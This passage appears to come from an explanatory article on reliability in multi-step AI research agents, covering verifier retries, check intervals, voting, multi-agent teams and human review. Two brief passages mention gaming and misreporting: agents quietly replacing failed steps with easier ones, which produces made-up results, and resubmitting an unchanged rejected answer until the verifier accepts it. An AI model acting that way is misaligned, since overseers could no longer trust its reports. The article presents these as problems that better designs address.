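Some of this improvement comes from the extra research that rejections prompted. To test whether computation alone could explain the system's lead, the researchers ran SLEUTH, the strongest competing system, eight times per question and took its most common answer. This used 12% more computation than their system but reached only 64.7% on BrowseComp-Plus. Even if a question counted as correct when any of the eight runs got it right, SLEUTH would have reached 70.0%.

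More retries didn't always improve accuracy. On BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy was 67.3% with one retry, 72.0% with two, 73.3% with five and 66.0% with ten. The drop at ten was 11 questions in a single trial, so it may be partly chance. But repeated checks also give a wrong answer more chances to be accepted. If a check misses a wrong answer one time in five, independently each time, an agent that keeps submitting that answer will get it accepted within five attempts 67% of the time. In the logs, 24 of the 101 findings that the verifier accepted after an earlier rejection apparently had the same answer and sources as before, which hints at this problem.

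The design of the check matters too. Chen, Wang and Qu cite evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) found that a checker with web access tended to redo the whole task and repeat the agent's mistakes. It caught more errors when it worked through small questions aimed at likely weak points. For a claim that method A beats method B, one such question is whether both methods were tested on the same data.

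### What checking costs

Checking every step can take more work than checking less often. Suppose each step takes one unit of work, a check always detects an error, and the agent then redoes every step since the previous check. The table shows the average amount of work needed to get all ten steps right.

| Check after | Check costs 0.1 | Check costs 1 | Check costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 12 | 22 | 67 |
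| Every 2 steps | 13 | 19 | 43 |
| Every 5 steps | 17 | 20 | 34 |
| The last step only | 29 | 32 | 43 |

An operator can therefore run a cheap program after every step but should save an expensive reviewer for a few points. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the best interval between checks and tests it on GPT-6 Astra. The formula gave the cheapest interval at every price per check tested, but a program did the checking, which is the easy case.

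When several checks are available, those that take the least compute should run first. *VReAct* (2026) does this by using a model as judge only where fixed tests are inconclusive. It also reports a failed step as failed instead of quietly replacing it with an easier one. Its designers consider such replacements a common source of made-up results.

### Repeated attempts and a vote

If each attempt is correct 90% of the time, the majority of three independent attempts is correct 97.2% of the time, the same rate as with the better check in the first table. The harness can skip the third attempt when the first two agree, which reduces the total from 30 calls to about 22.

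The gain disappears if the attempts make the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports four tests in which 28 models approved or rejected items. One test asked whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. When one model answered the same item several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, and taking the majority of three answers barely helped. For open models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6. This figure describes an underlying tendency to go wrong on the same items, so it isn't the ρ in the earlier formulas.

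If three equally accurate models have this correlation of 0.6, their majority answer is right 92.7% of the time and the ten-step run succeeds 47% of the time. Adding more such models would never raise the run's success rate above about 60%.

Voting can also reduce reliability. If failed attempts agree on the same wrong answer, that answer usually wins, and a step that succeeds 40% of the time succeeds only 35% of the time with a majority vote of three. Voting on whole reports can have the same problem. If ten-step runs succeed 35% of the time, at least two out of three are right only 28% of the time. Voting after each step instead raises the success rate to 75% if errors are independent.

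Voting also requires a program to be able to tell when two answers match. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five attempts added only 2.0 percentage points on a programming test, where correct solutions can look quite different from one another. In literature work, voting therefore suits decisions to include or exclude a paper and numbers copied from a table better than it suits summaries.

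### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took voting much further with a system called MAKER. It solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving the puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly.

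Each call to GPT-4.1 mini covered a single move. The model received the rule for choosing moves, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The harness discarded overly long or badly formatted answers because these were wrong more often. It kept calling the model until one answer led every other by three votes.

With two competing answers and independent errors, a required lead of k votes gives a step success rate of

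1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If each attempt is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9) and the winning answer must lead by three votes (k = 3), each step succeeds 99.86% of the time and the ten-step run succeeds 98.6% of the time, using about 37 calls. With a fixed majority of three, the run uses 30 calls and succeeds 75% of the time. The first method does better because it adds votes only where the attempts disagree. The required lead also grows slowly with the length of the task. At an error rate of one in 1,000, increasing the lead from two to three raises the chance of completing all the moves from 35% to 99.9%.

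The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to devise one. It could work out each move from the current position and the previous move alone, every move had one correct answer, and most were about equally hard. A few had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle, but the correct answer still won each time. Most of the other errors seem to have been random slips, which voting removes. In two runs over the same 10,000 positions, the model never got the same one wrong twice. Li and Hai's models, by contrast, often repeated a wrong judgment, and voting doesn't correct errors of that kind.

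The method fails if the model is usually wrong on even a few steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied single-move calls and the same kind of vote to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles that take 143 moves, 16% of those that take 168 and none that take 195. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. Success on the 195-move puzzles rose to 76% when the model worked out several moves ahead each time its answers disagreed. Different models had trouble with different moves, so mixing models might also help.

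Some parts of a literature review, such as copying the sample size from each of 200 papers that state it clearly, resemble the Hanoi puzzle. Deciding what to search for next is more like the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, and nobody can supply the strategy for it in advance.

### Adding more agents

Splitting a task among several agents isn't enough by itself to make a pipeline reliable. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, design and test, with similar computing budgets.

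| Design | Average success | Turns per task | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, answers simply joined together | 37.0% | 11 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate one another | 47.7% | 26 | 7.8 |
| Central agent that directs and checks the others | 46.3% | 28 | 4.4 |
| Central agent plus contact between the others | 45.2% | 44 | 5.1 |

The paper's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and a central agent limits this to 4.4 times. The researchers estimated these figures from the text of the agents' logs, and they measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. A single agent failed 53% of the tasks, so 17 times as many failures would be impossible. Going by the success rates, independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and teams with a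 central agent failed about as often as a single agent. Once the researchers took other features of the teams into account, the amplification figure by itself had no significant effect on success.

A central agent that checks the work therefore seems to make up for what a team loses by splitting it, but on average does no more than that. The type of task matters much more. Central coordination raised success on financial analysis from 35% to 63%, because agents could study filings, news and operations separately. On a planning task where each move depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. On web research, debating agents did 9% better than a single agent, and independent agents did 35% worse. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

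This evidence suggests that using a team of agents is reasonable for extracting data from separate papers, but less justified for a chain of searches in which each depends on the last.

### When a program can check every step

Machine-checked mathematics shows how a near-perfect check can make a long chain of steps more reliable. In October 2026, according to OpenAI, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later the proof had been written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every inference and rejects the whole proof if one fails.

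In terms of the formula, d is 1 and false alarms are negligible. An agent with unlimited retries will then complete all ten steps, taking about 11 attempts on average if each succeeds 90% of the time, and about 1,000 if each succeeds 1% of the time. Errors at each step slow the work but no longer lower the quality of the result. Organization still matters. Turali and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, in which early attempts lost track of the project's state and the successful one used a shared map of the statements and how they depended on each other.

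There is no comparable program for checking whether a search found all the relevant papers. A formal proof contains everything needed to check it, whereas the evidence against a literature search lies outside the report, in papers the agent never saw. Finding one missing paper shows that the list is incomplete, but further searches can't show that it's complete, because there is no full list to compare it with and estimates from overlapping searches depend on assumptions about what both searches missed. People also disagree about what counts as relevant. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that deep research agents have only partial ways to check their work. One of these is testing whether a citation supports its claim.

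The agent can, however, make a narrower claim that a program can check. Instead of "We found every relevant paper", it could say "we screened all 1,240 records that this query returned from PubMed on 3 November". A program can count the records and confirm that each has a decision and a reason. A person still has to judge whether the query was good, just as people using the proof checker Lean have to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

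### Where to put human checks

Correcting one of ten equally reliable steps raises the run's chance of success only from 35% to 39%. A person's check does more if it covers several steps. If four steps produce the list of papers, and a person can fix any errors from those steps by correcting the list, the run succeeds 53% of the time. When the steps differ in reliability, checking the weakest one also helps, as in the earlier example of a pipeline with one hard step.

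Checking early steps first reduces rework, even though, by the multiplication rule alone, correcting any one of several equally reliable steps improves the pipeline's overall reliability by the same amount. If the first two steps each fail 10% of the time, at least one goes wrong in 19% of runs. If a person finds the error straight away, the agent has to redo two steps, but if they find it at the end, the agent may have to redo all ten. Early outputs also tend to be short. Reading a plan and a query takes minutes, while looking for their effects in a finished report can take hours and may reveal nothing.

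A person should therefore check the plan first. In an example from *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), an agent had to name the paternal grandmother of a Scottish earl. A small model planned the search and asked for the earl's mother instead of his father. The search agent correctly found the mother, so a check of that search would have found no error. Anyone who read the plan could have seen the mistake. For a literature review, the person should check the question, the inclusion criteria and what the user wants to exclude.

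The list of papers comes next, along with the queries that produced it. A specialist may spot a missing paper in seconds, which a model can't do by checking the finished report against its sources. Turali and colleagues' results suggest how much a better list could help. On BrowseComp-Plus, their model answered 93% of questions correctly when they gave it the right documents, compared with 73% when the agents had to find them. Supplying documents made almost no difference on the other two question sets, but the researchers had cut many of those documents short.

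The remaining time should go to the claims that the conclusion depends on. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) points out that checking a step's inputs can't catch an error made in the step itself. An agent with a perfect list of papers can still misread a table or overstate a result. Wang, Feng and colleagues also found much higher error rates when agents chose between candidates or wrote the final answer than when they searched.

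A person with one hour to check an agent's review of methods A and B might spend 10 minutes on the plan and queries and 20 on the list of papers, including some the agent rejected. The remaining half hour is enough to compare six claims with the passages cited for them, at five minutes each. Programs can check that every identifier exists and every quotation matches its source, so the person doesn't have to.
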